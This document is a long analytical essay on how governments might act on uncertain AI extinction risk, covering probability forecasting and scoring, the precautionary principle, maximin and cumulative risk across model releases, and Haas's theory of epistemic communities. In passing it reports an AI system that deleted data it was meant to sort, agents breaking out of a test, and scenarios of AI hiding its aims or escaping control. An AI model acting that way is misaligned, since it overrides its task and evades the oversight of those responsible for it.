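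This score is measured in nats. Ben would lose slightly more by giving 57 per cent to heads on a fair coin. He can exaggerate rare dangers a hundredfold and still score better than Anna overall if he is slightly better on everyday questions. Someone who ignored the scores and counted outcomes would have to see about 300 independent events of this kind fail to occur before concluding with 95 per cent confidence that Ben's 1 per cent was too high, and no such series exists for human extinction.

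Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never forecasts below 1 per cent. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably, by the logarithmic score, which forecaster is better. Their figure is so large partly because the two forecasters judge different events, so chance differences between the events affect the scores far more than the difference in skill does. If both judged the same events, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Nobody has a record that long either, so track records still can't reliably show which forecaster is better, even though the original figure overstates the difficulty.

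A related problem affects forecasts of quantities such as financial losses. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that two forecasts can differ enormously on the most extreme values and still get almost the same expected score under any proper scoring rule. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) extends this result and concludes that such rules are a poor way to compare forecasts of extremes. Both papers consider forecasts over a range of possible values, so their results don't directly cover a yes-or-no event like extinction.

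The scoring rule penalises the opposite mistake more heavily. Saying 0.01 per cent when the truth is 1 per cent brings an average penalty of about 0.036 nats, nearly four times that for Ben's error, and the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range. This is only partly a fault, because someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent should report about 0.5 per cent, which for a one-off event is the right overall probability given their beliefs.

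### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. They say that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, for example, the businesses and researchers who rely on such models would be most affected. A tipster at the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain the odds, because nobody has to bet, but officials who restrict people have to explain why, and they can't if the forecaster never explained the probability estimate to them.

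In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (September 2024), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replied that this principle would invalidate a huge share of existing law. He is right about the strict version, since reasonable people reject plenty of legitimate laws. A weaker version, which requires a government to give reasons that the people who bear the costs can examine, is harder to dispute. An unexplained probability estimate of 10 per cent does not meet that requirement.

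The weaker version also applies to a government that does nothing. People who live with the dangers of unrestricted AI development can reasonably ask why officials think those dangers are small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions, but they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a prediction about the same unprecedented future. In a reply titled *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus asks how much restrictions would increase that risk.

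### Tokson's case for acting without a number

Tokson mainly argues that governments have never waited for exact odds. They have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate the risks, and he thinks the possibility of a catastrophe justifies choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. He concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater. For climate change and pandemics, scientists could also tell officials what was causing the harm: greenhouse gases warm the planet, and infected people pass on pathogens. His precedents therefore show that a government can regulate without a precise probability, but they are weaker support for regulating when experts don't agree on how the harm would happen.

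Tokson also thinks the estimates are better supported than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. Extinction by AI is unprecedented, but its components have partial precedents. AI already beats people at chess, Go and many tests. AI systems have pursued the wrong goal; one that was supposed to sort data quickly deleted it all instead. Humans and invasive animals have driven other species extinct. Tokson proposes estimating the probability of each component and multiplying those probabilities.

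Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Uncertainty about each step also compounds. If reasonable guesses for each of three steps range from 10 to 50 per cent, their product ranges from 0.1 to 12.5 per cent, which is about as wide as the spread among the tournament's AI experts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models the risk with four probabilities, reports finding no expert estimates of any of them and uses rough guesses instead.

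The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that an argument that follows one route to disaster leaves out the others, so it gives a lower bound on the total risk. An argument that lists the ways humanity might survive will probably miss some, so it gives an upper bound. Dung recommends using both to find a range. This helps account for overlooked scenarios, but the range is only as accurate as the guesses used to produce it. Tokson's precedents are better evidence that each step could happen than of how likely it is.

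Tokson also relies on a survey when he writes that a majority of AI experts give at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or its equivalent. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, this was true for only one of the four relevant questions, which asked about humans failing to control AI. Even on that question the share was 51.4 per cent, which exceeds half by less than the sampling error. The survey supports the claim of a majority only at the lower threshold of 5 per cent.

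Even the 5 per cent estimate may depend heavily on how the researchers asked the question. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question's format. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think their own respondents' technical training may have protected them from an effect that large, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

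### Defending "not negligible" without a number

Experts who say only that the risk isn't negligible, because no particular number is reliable, are still estimating a probability, as *A case for nuanced risk assessment* argues, though more vaguely. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes research on geopolitical forecasts which found that replacing numbers with words made the forecasts less accurate, especially for very rare events. But people can also interpret the same number differently. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure was about a thousand times lower.

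The claim that AI catastrophe is plausible can rest on reasons rather than probability estimates. Governments ignore alien invasion because there is no evidence that aliens are coming. But companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people, and nobody has a reliable way to align it. An official, or a company facing restrictions, can check both of these facts. They don't make catastrophe likely, but anyone who calls it negligible needs a reason to think one of the remaining steps is close to impossible. LeCun has offered one, arguing that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. People can debate whether he is right without first agreeing on a percentage.

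*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues similarly. It treats the danger as credible if there is even a 1 per cent chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology they can't be confident humanity would survive. That probability is largely about technological progress. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters can usefully predict progress in AI, because they can check such predictions and learn from their mistakes. The rest of the argument depends on the words "can't be confident", which put the burden of proof on whoever says the technology is safe.

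So experts can defend calling the risk "not negligible" without giving a number, but a government can't decide from that how much to sacrifice to reduce it. A sacrifice that is justified if the risk is 10 per cent may be absurd if the risk is 0.01 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible, which officials can support without a probability estimate. Officials need to know more before adopting policies that require large sacrifices. Karger, who produces forecasts for a living, told Rodriguez and Harris that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from a crowd, and easier to rely on analysts who can describe the mechanisms that matter.

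### Whether agreement counts when experts share biases

Averaging many people's guesses removes errors that point in different directions, but not errors they all share. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts on the questions with known answers. But on four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists gave them 24.6 per cent. Most forecasters were wrong in the same direction, so combining their answers couldn't have helped much.

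Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk share an upward bias, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Such self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was around 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. The study attributes much of the gap to self-selection, along with differences in wording and timing. Surveying more people from the same audience would have made the estimate more precise but would not have removed the bias from self-selection.

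Agreement is better evidence when it comes from people whose biases differ. In 2022, superforecasters and AI experts disagreed widely about the risk of extinction. But in 2026 both groups thought a smaller AI disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, was likely. The median estimate was 70 per cent among superforecasters, usually the more sceptical group, and 62 per cent among AI experts. Narayanan and Kapoor have even less reason to exaggerate, yet they agreed with the *AI 2027* team that rapid, secret improvements in AI could be catastrophic. Their agreement doesn't show whether the chance is 1 per cent or 20, but it is harder to dismiss as groupthink than another high estimate from someone who already worked on AI risk.

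## The precautionary argument, premise by premise

An expert who can defend only the words "not negligible" may still have enough to advise a government, provided that governments ought to act on some dangers before anyone can measure them. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would be irreversible.
3. Nobody has a reliable method of preventing it.
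4. When a danger is plausible and irreversible and nobody can reliably prevent it, a government should take precautions, even if experts disagree about how the harm would come about.
5. So experts who agree on the first three points may advise governments to take precautions.

The thin consensus supplies the premise that catastrophe is plausible. It also comes close to supplying the premise about prevention, because some of the possible catastrophes involve misaligned systems and nobody can reliably align such systems. But not building them would prevent those catastrophes without any progress on alignment, if everyone complied, which helps explain the appeal of a halt.

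The premise about irreversibility follows almost directly from the definition of an AI catastrophe. It matters to the argument because it means people could not learn from the disaster. Engineers made cars safer by studying crashes, but nobody would be left to study an extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that humanity may have only one chance to get advanced AI right. That claim is slightly too strong, because smaller failures may come first. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test did damage that people could recover from and learn from. How much warning to expect depends on how the catastrophe would happen, and the experts disagree about that.

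The remaining premise is about how governments ought to behave, and computer scientists have no special authority over that. AI experts can tell a minister that the facts meet the conditions for precaution, but it is up to the minister and the voters to decide whether to accept precaution as a rule.

### Weak and strong versions

The many precautionary principles differ in how much they demand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives two standard examples. The weaker one comes from the Rio Declaration, adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under this principle, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This rules out one reason for delay but does not specify which measures to take.

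The stronger one comes from the 1998 Wingspread Conference, a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. Under their principle, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists haven't fully established some of the cause-and-effect relationships.

Both versions grew out of frustration with slow responses to past hazards. When the European Environment Agency reviewed a set of old hazards in 2001, it found that many years or decades, and in some cases more than a century, had often passed between someone identifying a problem and anyone acting effectively on it. That is a reason to distrust calls for more proof, although a review of hazards that people should have tackled sooner can't show how many other early warnings were false.

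The law professor Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the principle, thinks the weak version is trivial because everyone already follows it, but the debate about AI suggests that some people don't. Druzin and colleagues quote John McGinnis, who argues that governments should postpone any regulation aimed at existential risk from AI until regulators know more. The weak version rules out this argument, though McGinnis also has another, about the benefits of AI. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, treats the weak version as a rule for choosing decision methods, under which governments should avoid any that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. A cost-benefit analysis that can't begin without a probability of extinction would be one such method.

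Druzin and colleagues argue that experts generally agree the risk of extinction is above zero, and that under the precautionary principle this is enough to oblige states to regulate AI under international law. They have some support from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which held in 2011 that states' duty of care applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence is insufficient. But a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as a general rule of law, and at least one legal scholar thinks it covers only the environment.

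The fallback position, that the precautionary principle permits states to act without requiring them to, is easier to defend. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled in 2001 that a country may in good faith base its health policy on a respected minority opinion. By that standard, a government defending its AI restrictions in a trade dispute wouldn't need even a thin consensus among experts.

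*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes one explanation of why ignorance about the mechanism might count in favour of caution. Suppose a regulator understands the consequences of one option well, while the consequences of another depend heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that counts only the known risks will make the poorly understood option look safer than it is. This fits advanced AI quite well, since nobody can list everything that a system smarter than people might do. But some of the surprises could be pleasant, such as cures for diseases, and halting AI development might bring unpleasant surprises of its own.

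### Testing Gardiner's conditions for maximin

A government that accepts the strong version still has to choose among its options. The usual rule is maximin, under which it picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Tokson's case for regulating AI relies on this rule.

Maximin is foolish as a general rule. Suppose one option is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, and another is worth 15 or 5. Someone using maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if things are 99 per cent likely to go well. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it a terrible idea for regulatory policy in general, but attractive in some circumstances.

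The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to pin down those circumstances, drawing on the work of John Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions:

- The decision-makers can't know how likely the outcomes are, or their knowledge is extremely insecure.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
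- The outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The premium is small, the policy covers the loss, and most people would rather be insured than keep the premium.

**Unknown likelihoods.** AI nearly meets this condition because estimates differ widely and there is little to check them against. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein mentions AI as a technology that some people think carries an uncertain risk of catastrophe. People who trust the estimates will deny that AI meets the condition, but they also have less need for maximin. If the chance of extinction is 5 per cent, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning justifies large sacrifices to reduce it.

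**Realistic outcomes.** This requirement is in tension with the previous one, because a government has to know something about the odds to tell a realistic catastrophe from a fantasy. Hopster, who defends a version of the principle, writes that all the scholars working on it seem to agree on some such requirement, so "not zero", the standard that Druzin and colleagues start from, is too low. David Resnik, another defender, would judge plausibility by scientific criteria such as coherence, analogy, precedent and precision. AI catastrophe does reasonably well on analogy, because of parallels such as Tokson's with extinct species, but badly on precedent and precision. It probably still passes, for the same reasons that make the danger hard to call negligible.

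**Unacceptable alternatives.** Extinction is unacceptable if anything is. But using maximin also requires a precaution that guarantees an acceptable minimum. In Steel's summary of Gardiner, the precaution must assure that catastrophe will be avoided. No AI policy gives that assurance. A worldwide halt would come closest, but someone might still build a dangerous system in secret.

**Gains that matter little.** This condition is the hardest to meet for AI. McGinnis thinks that AI's large benefits are certain and its existential risk is not. Tokson concedes that regulation might be a mistake if the benefits lost are likely to outweigh the harms avoided. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes.

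In one reply, the economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition as covering outcomes so bad that no gain can make up for them. On this reading, people can value AI's benefits highly and still refuse to risk human survival for them. Another reply is that a pause only delays the benefits, while extinction eliminates them. In *Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even a delay of several million years would be brief compared with the future humanity could have. On that scale, the loss from a ten-year pause is almost zero.

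But Bostrom also counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as an existential catastrophe. A temporary pause that became a permanent ban might then cause one of the disasters that precaution is meant to prevent. And few people think on Bostrom's timescale. If advanced AI could prevent 5 million deaths a year (an invented figure), a ten-year delay would mean 50 million preventable deaths. A government might accept those deaths to avoid extinction, but it couldn't claim that the delay matters little.

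Gardiner's conditions therefore support precautions that require little sacrifice much better than they support a long halt, and even those precautions don't guarantee safety. Steel objects more generally that conditions this strict make the decision easy. Everyone already favours a precaution that requires almost no sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe. Governments need help with hard trade-offs, which are common in AI policy.

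### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein mainly criticizes the strong version of the precautionary principle. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he argues that this version gives no guidance because it forbids every course of action, including inaction. Continued AI development might end in catastrophe, but a halt in the most careful countries might let careless ones take the lead, or leave everyone without AI's help against the next pandemic. If a possible disaster is enough to rule out an option, the principle rules out both continuing and halting.

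A common reply is that hardly anyone holds the principle that Sunstein attacks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are typically unequal. That reply works for precautions with minor side effects, such as higher prices, but not for those that might themselves be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, think restrictions on AI would probably raise the risk of extinction. Steel also recognizes that a minimum standard of evidence won't remove the contradiction, which returns whenever the evidence that the precaution would cause harm meets the standard.

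Steel's own answer is proportionality, which he divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that if a version of the principle justifies a measure, the same version must not also count against it. By a "version" he means a complete instruction that specifies the harm, the amount of evidence needed and the precaution. Efficiency requires the government to prefer the less costly of the measures that can be consistently recommended.

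One version of the precautionary principle is "If there is a realistic possibility that a policy will lead to extinction, reject it." This counts against unrestricted development, but it also counts against a national halt if a careless rival might realistically take over, so a government can't use it to justify the halt. A version that requires more evidence is "If there is strong evidence that a policy will lead to extinction, reject it." That might separate the two policies, but only if the evidence against one is stronger, which the experts dispute. A law that makes AI companies report serious accidents passes even the first version, because it is hard to think of a realistic way for such a law to cause extinction.

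Proportionality saves the principle from contradiction, but it means that the more badly a measure could backfire, the more a government has to know about causes before using the principle to support it. Sunstein might not object. In *Laws of Fear* he defends maximin for extremely bad outcomes to which nobody can assign probabilities, and Druzin and colleagues note that he endorses an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators would allow a large margin of safety but choose the least costly means of achieving it.

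### When every option could end in extinction

Maximin has another problem with AI, even for people who reject Sunstein's objection. If extinction is possible whatever a government does, then a halt, a licensing system and no regulation all have the same worst outcome, and maximin can't rank them. The philosopher Martin Peterson has described a similar rule, which excludes any option with a non-zero chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome. On the same assumption about AI, it would exclude every option.

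The result can be worse than a tie. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it, but the lake might recover by itself, or die whatever anyone does. The chemical would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals.

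| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing about the lake, because a dead lake with sick animals is worse than a dead lake. Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice. The same reasoning applies if humanity is at risk instead of the lake and the proposed remedy is a burdensome safety measure that might fail. The worst outcome of adopting the measure is extinction after years of sacrifice, which is slightly worse than extinction without the sacrifice. Maximin, which Tokson uses to argue for regulation, would therefore favour government inaction.

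Minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, gives the opposite answer about the lake. Regret is the gap between what an option yields and the best that any option would have yielded in the same situation. The maximum regret is 5 for adding the chemical (when it turns out to be useless) and 7 for doing nothing (when the chemical would have worked), so the rule favours the chemical. If extinction counts as bad enough, the rule will favour almost any AI safety measure that might work, as long as the measure couldn't cause extinction itself. But to use the rule, a government has to put a figure on how bad extinction is, not just rank it as the worst outcome.

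The best reply is to compare how likely the worst outcomes are, rather than the outcomes themselves. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb for this, maxipok, which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes and argues against. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A policy with a 3 per cent chance of extinction would beat one with an 8 per cent chance, even though extinction is possible under both.

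Such rules need careful wording. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, examines a rule that rejects whichever of two options is more likely to be fatal, and rules out neither if they are equally likely to be fatal. The clause about ties conflicts with the plausible idea that, other things being equal, a lower chance of a bad outcome is better. If two AI policies carry the same risk of extinction but one makes a recession less likely, that one is surely better. A government could avoid this conflict by letting other considerations break ties, but Stewart also proves an impossibility result for a version without the clause about ties.

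Even a well-worded rule of this kind would require a government to give up any benefit, no matter how large, for the smallest reduction in the risk of extinction. The government would also need to know which policy carries the lower risk. For that it would need a judgement about how each measure would change the risk, though not precise probabilities, and the thin consensus contains no such judgement.

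### One release or a hundred

A precautionary principle needs a threshold, because nobody can take precautions against everything. Johanna Thoma (2022) pointed out in *Time for caution* that many small risks can each fall below the threshold and still add up to a large one. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has since applied this problem to AI.

Suppose a government takes precautions against anything with at least a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Companies plan to release 100 AI models, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one, and the risks are independent. (All the numbers are made up.) Each release falls well below the threshold. The chance that at least one of the 100 causes a catastrophe is:

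1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

That is about 9.5 per cent, far above the threshold. A government would allow all 100 releases if it looked at them one at a time, but would take precautions if it looked at the whole series.

Keeping a running total only partly helps. The total passes 1 per cent with the eleventh release, but by then the first ten models are out and have done no harm. The eleventh adds the same 0.1 per cent as each of the others did, so it is hard to explain to its developer why this model is the one to stop. Vredenburgh adds that the threshold is probably vague, so no single release ever seems to cross it. For a single release, the principle might even require a government to go ahead, because the risk is so small and the benefits, in medicine for example, are significant.

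The problem is most obvious when danger builds up gradually. Before a financial crisis, banks can run down their cash reserves for years without trouble, because a bank that runs short can borrow from others. Eventually the reserves are so low that one shock endangers the whole system. Vredenburgh thinks the spread of AI through political, economic and military institutions could weaken society in a similar way, without any single release causing it.

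The natural reply is to apply the principle to the whole series. Governments usually make laws for classes of products, and a law on AI releases would cover the hundredth model as well as the first. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, each of the 100 releases could carry a risk of about 0.01 per cent. Nobody can measure a risk that small in an AI model, so the law would have to limit something officials can observe, such as the models' capabilities. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take such a long view, given how they have handled climate change. That prediction may be right, but it doesn't make judging each release separately any more reasonable.

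A harder problem is that the total risk depends on how the harm would happen. The figure of 9.5 per cent comes from treating each release as an independent risk. If all 100 models relied on the same safety method, and the only danger was a hidden flaw in it that would make every model catastrophic, the total risk would be about 0.1 per cent, the same as for one model. If each new model was more powerful and more dangerous than the last, the total could be much higher than 9.5 per cent. So experts need some view of how the harm would happen before they can tell a government that the series crosses its threshold, even though the precautionary argument was supposed to work without one.

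### A reason to act, or a reason for a particular act

The argument succeeds with the weak version of the principle. A minister who accepts that version can't dismiss AI catastrophe just because experts can't give a reliable probability or agree on a mechanism. This gives the minister a reason to act, and may even require some modest steps. In a 2001 dispute between Ireland and the United Kingdom over a nuclear fuel plant, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the risks and devise ways to deal with them. The economist Alan Randall thinks a government needs less evidence to justify a remedy if it is likely to reveal more about the threat. Countries can share what they know about AI and study its dangers without first agreeing on how a catastrophe would unfold.

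The argument gives much weaker support to any particular large measure. Sandin argues that an action is precautionary only with respect to a particular harm, and that people should state which. The minister's experts could therefore defend both a halt and support for the most careful companies as precautions, each against a different danger. The OECD describes a similar situation in energy policy, where the main question is which choice would be precautionary rather than whether to apply the principle.

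Steel uses arsenic in drinking water to illustrate the weak version's shortcomings. A government that follows this version won't wait for certainty before setting a limit, but the principle doesn't determine whether the limit should be 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion. Toxicologists can help choose because they agree that the arsenic causes the harm and that less of it is safer. AI experts who share only the thin consensus can urge the minister to set a limit, but they will disagree about what to limit and whether less of it would be safer.

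## Why epistemic community theory requires shared causal beliefs

In Haas's theory of epistemic communities, agreement about causes, like the toxicologists' agreement about arsenic, helps explain how experts influence governments.

The theory starts from Haas's view that governments often don't know their own interests when a problem is technical. Many scholars of international politics assume instead that a government knows its interests and only has to work out how to pursue them. Most ministers know whether they want cheaper steel, but in 1980 few could have said whether their country had an interest in protecting the ozone layer. When officials don't know what they want, the people who explain the problem to them can influence what they decide to want.

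### What members of an epistemic community share

Under Haas's full definition, the experts in an epistemic community must also have an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy in their field. They may come from several disciplines and don't have to be natural scientists. He spells out the four things they share:

1. Principled beliefs, which are values that give them a reason to act.
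2. Causal beliefs, which come from studying what produces the main problems in their field, and which they use to work out how possible policies would lead to the outcomes they want.
3. Notions of validity, which are the group's own standards for judging whether a claim is sound.
4. A policy enterprise, which is a set of practices they direct at those problems, presumably because they think people will be better off as a result.

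Causal beliefs connect the problem to the remedy. A doctor who thinks a disease spreads through water has a reason to recommend cleaning the water, but one who knows only that many people are dying has no reason to prefer clean water to clean air. The political scientist Mai'a Cross describes governments facing nearly the same choice over cholera in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013). Everyone knew that cholera was deadly, but scientists had long disagreed about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused it. When they agreed on the cause in the late 1890s, governments were able to adopt international sanitary guidelines for the first time.

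Haas uses shared beliefs to distinguish epistemic communities from other groups that take part in making policy:

| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, government agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

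Economists as a whole are a profession, because they share methods but want different things for society. A smaller group of them, such as Keynesians, can be an epistemic community.

The experts who hold the thin consensus on AI share at least one value, since they all want to prevent a catastrophe, but they share very few beliefs about what would cause one. That puts them with interest groups and social movements in Haas's table. They could still influence policy, as social movements have changed plenty of laws, but Haas's theory wouldn't explain their success.

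Some smaller groups of AI experts come closer to his definition. The *AI 2027* team has a detailed shared account of how AI could escape control, while Narayanan and Kapoor share a different account of how AI will affect the world. A government that listened to both would face two rival communities, and Cross expects conflicting evidence from rivals to make it harder for any one community to succeed.

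Haas adds a test of sincerity. If new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. An expert who predicts that a certain kind of training will produce systems that hide their aims can turn out to be wrong and then withdraw. If the expert says only that AI might somehow cause a catastrophe, the claim is very hard to refute, so officials have less chance to see whether evidence would change the expert's mind. The other half of the thin consensus is easier to refute, because a single reliable alignment method would be enough.

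### How experts gain influence

According to Haas, the process has three parts: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. Officials become uncertain when their success depends on what other governments do, or when they can only partly estimate the consequences of acting. They often ask for help only after a crisis, which experts sometimes cause themselves by publishing alarming results. The experts then interpret the problem for them. If the experts also win posts in ministries and international bodies, their views can become part of the routine, which is how Adler and Haas think their influence lasts.

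Experts use causal beliefs mainly to interpret problems for governments. They can explain what causes a problem, the likely results of each option, and who would gain or lose. They can show how a solution to one problem might make another worse. They can help a government identify its own interests, which may change once it understands where a problem comes from. They can also help write the policy, although officials sometimes want this help only to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it goes badly.

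The thin consensus lets experts say something about a country's interests. A minister who had thought of AI only as a source of economic growth might learn that the country also has an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, which would be an important change. But the experts could not jointly explain what a licensing law would do, whom it would hurt or which other dangers it might increase.

Haas thinks officials need an account of how one process affects another, rather than raw data or guesses about probability. Experts have to interpret the data to produce that account.

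Much of the public argument about AI risk consists of the guesses that Haas excludes. A minister who hears that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent rather than 5 learns that the problem is more serious, but not whether licensing would help. Haas accepts that officials may want statistics to judge how serious a situation is, but warns that officials can also use statistics to justify a policy of "wait and watch", which leaves the decision to their successors.

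He probably goes too far in setting probabilities aside, since a government can't decide how much to sacrifice without some idea of how likely the danger is. But to choose between a halt and a licensing law, it also needs to know how much each would lower that likelihood, and experts can't estimate this without some account of how the catastrophe would happen. Even if the forecasters in the 2022 tournament had all agreed on a probability, the minister would still have needed advice on how to reduce it.

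### What happens when experts split

Haas reviewed earlier research on scientific advice and observed that when experts divide into factions, politics tends to determine the outcome. Those studies found that scientists' influence on American policy was slight and short-lived at best. Even technical decisions are partly about who gets what and who pays for it, so politicians always have their own reasons to prefer one option. A shared faith in the scientific method doesn't stop scientists from disagreeing or protect them from pressure where they work.

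If one of the minister's four AI experts recommends a halt and another recommends helping the most careful companies stay ahead, the minister can choose whichever policy the party prefers and still claim to be following expert advice. The experts would make the policy more credible but have little effect on its content.

Haas doesn't discuss experts who agree about a danger but disagree about everything else. Their agreement might still limit what politicians can do. It would be awkward for a minister to call AI catastrophe a fantasy after four experts who otherwise disagreed had called it plausible. The minister could choose on political grounds only where the experts disagreed, but for AI that includes nearly every question about what to do.

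Experts who agree on causes don't always favour new rules. When governments tried to coordinate their policies on international commodity trade, new research led experts to agree that cooperation would not benefit everyone, and the effort collapsed. AI experts who came to share causal beliefs might similarly agree that some popular safety measure was useless.

### Whether thin agreement could still be enough

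Haas makes shared causal beliefs part of his definition of an epistemic community, so every such community has them. The evidence is weaker for the separate claim that experts need these beliefs to have influence. The 1992 collection of studies that Haas introduced covered five epistemic communities and two groups that resembled them. Its contributors compared countries where experts were active with countries where they weren't. These comparisons can help show that the experts made a difference, but not which of their four shared traits was responsible.

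Later work hasn't settled whether shared causal beliefs are necessary. Cross complains that most researchers have studied single cases, usually of scientists. One of them, Anthony Zito, admitted he had deliberately picked an easy test. Claire Dunlop objected that Haas never made clear which of his four criteria matters most. To show that shared causal beliefs are necessary, someone would have to examine experts who lacked them but had everything else, including prestige and access to ministers, and find that they usually failed to influence policy.

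Haas focuses on whether experts influence policy, not on whether their advice is correct, and this also slightly strengthens the case that the thin consensus is enough. If governments only have to accept a causal belief, experts don't have to prove it. Cross gives the example of American arms control experts during the Cold War. Emanuel Adler called their knowledge "imaginary" because nobody could test a theory of nuclear war without fighting one, but policymakers treated the theory as if it were proven. AI experts can't test claims about human extinction by experiment either, so they might also be able to influence policy without proof.

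The nuclear strategists did share a theory, however. They thought that defences against missiles could make war more likely, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. That gave governments a reason to limit defensive missiles in particular, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1972 treaty. The example therefore suggests that experts can succeed with causal beliefs that are untested, but not that they can succeed without any.

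Cross's revision of the theory is more promising for AI experts. She argues that epistemic communities vary in strength, and that the strongest combine recognised expertise with internal cohesion. She would measure cohesion by how a group selects and trains its members, the frequency and quality of their meetings, and how far they share professional norms and a culture. She thinks a group with strong social ties can overcome an initial disagreement about substance and become more persuasive to outsiders.

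Her best illustration is a committee of generals and admirals who advise the European Union. These officers have similar training and overlapping careers, and they report little trouble reaching consensus. When a government gives its officer firm instructions that conflict with the group's view, the officer often skips the meeting and sends a deputy to read out the instructions.

AI experts have some of the same advantages. Many attend the same conferences, and some worked together on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Meeting and working together regularly could help them agree on more. But Cross expects members of an epistemic community to interpret information similarly and to want the same things done about it. She says that political scientists at their annual conference are not such a community because they agree so little about policy. The same is true of AI researchers at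 their conferences. Cohesion may help experts reach a thick consensus, but Cross doesn't claim that it can replace one.

Her proposal is also a hypothesis, which she hopes other researchers will test by comparing strong communities with weak ones. Cohesion may help generals persuade a government, but if they agree partly out of loyalty, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If AI experts already share some biases, closer ties could likewise make their advice more influential but less reliable.

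### Ozone, from a hypothesis to a treaty

The best-known case for testing the theory is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. Haas treats it as the work of an epistemic community. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, presents it as precaution and credits a legal petition with forcing the US government to plan for action long before the science was certain. If Morris is right, governments may not have needed the kind of knowledge Haas describes.

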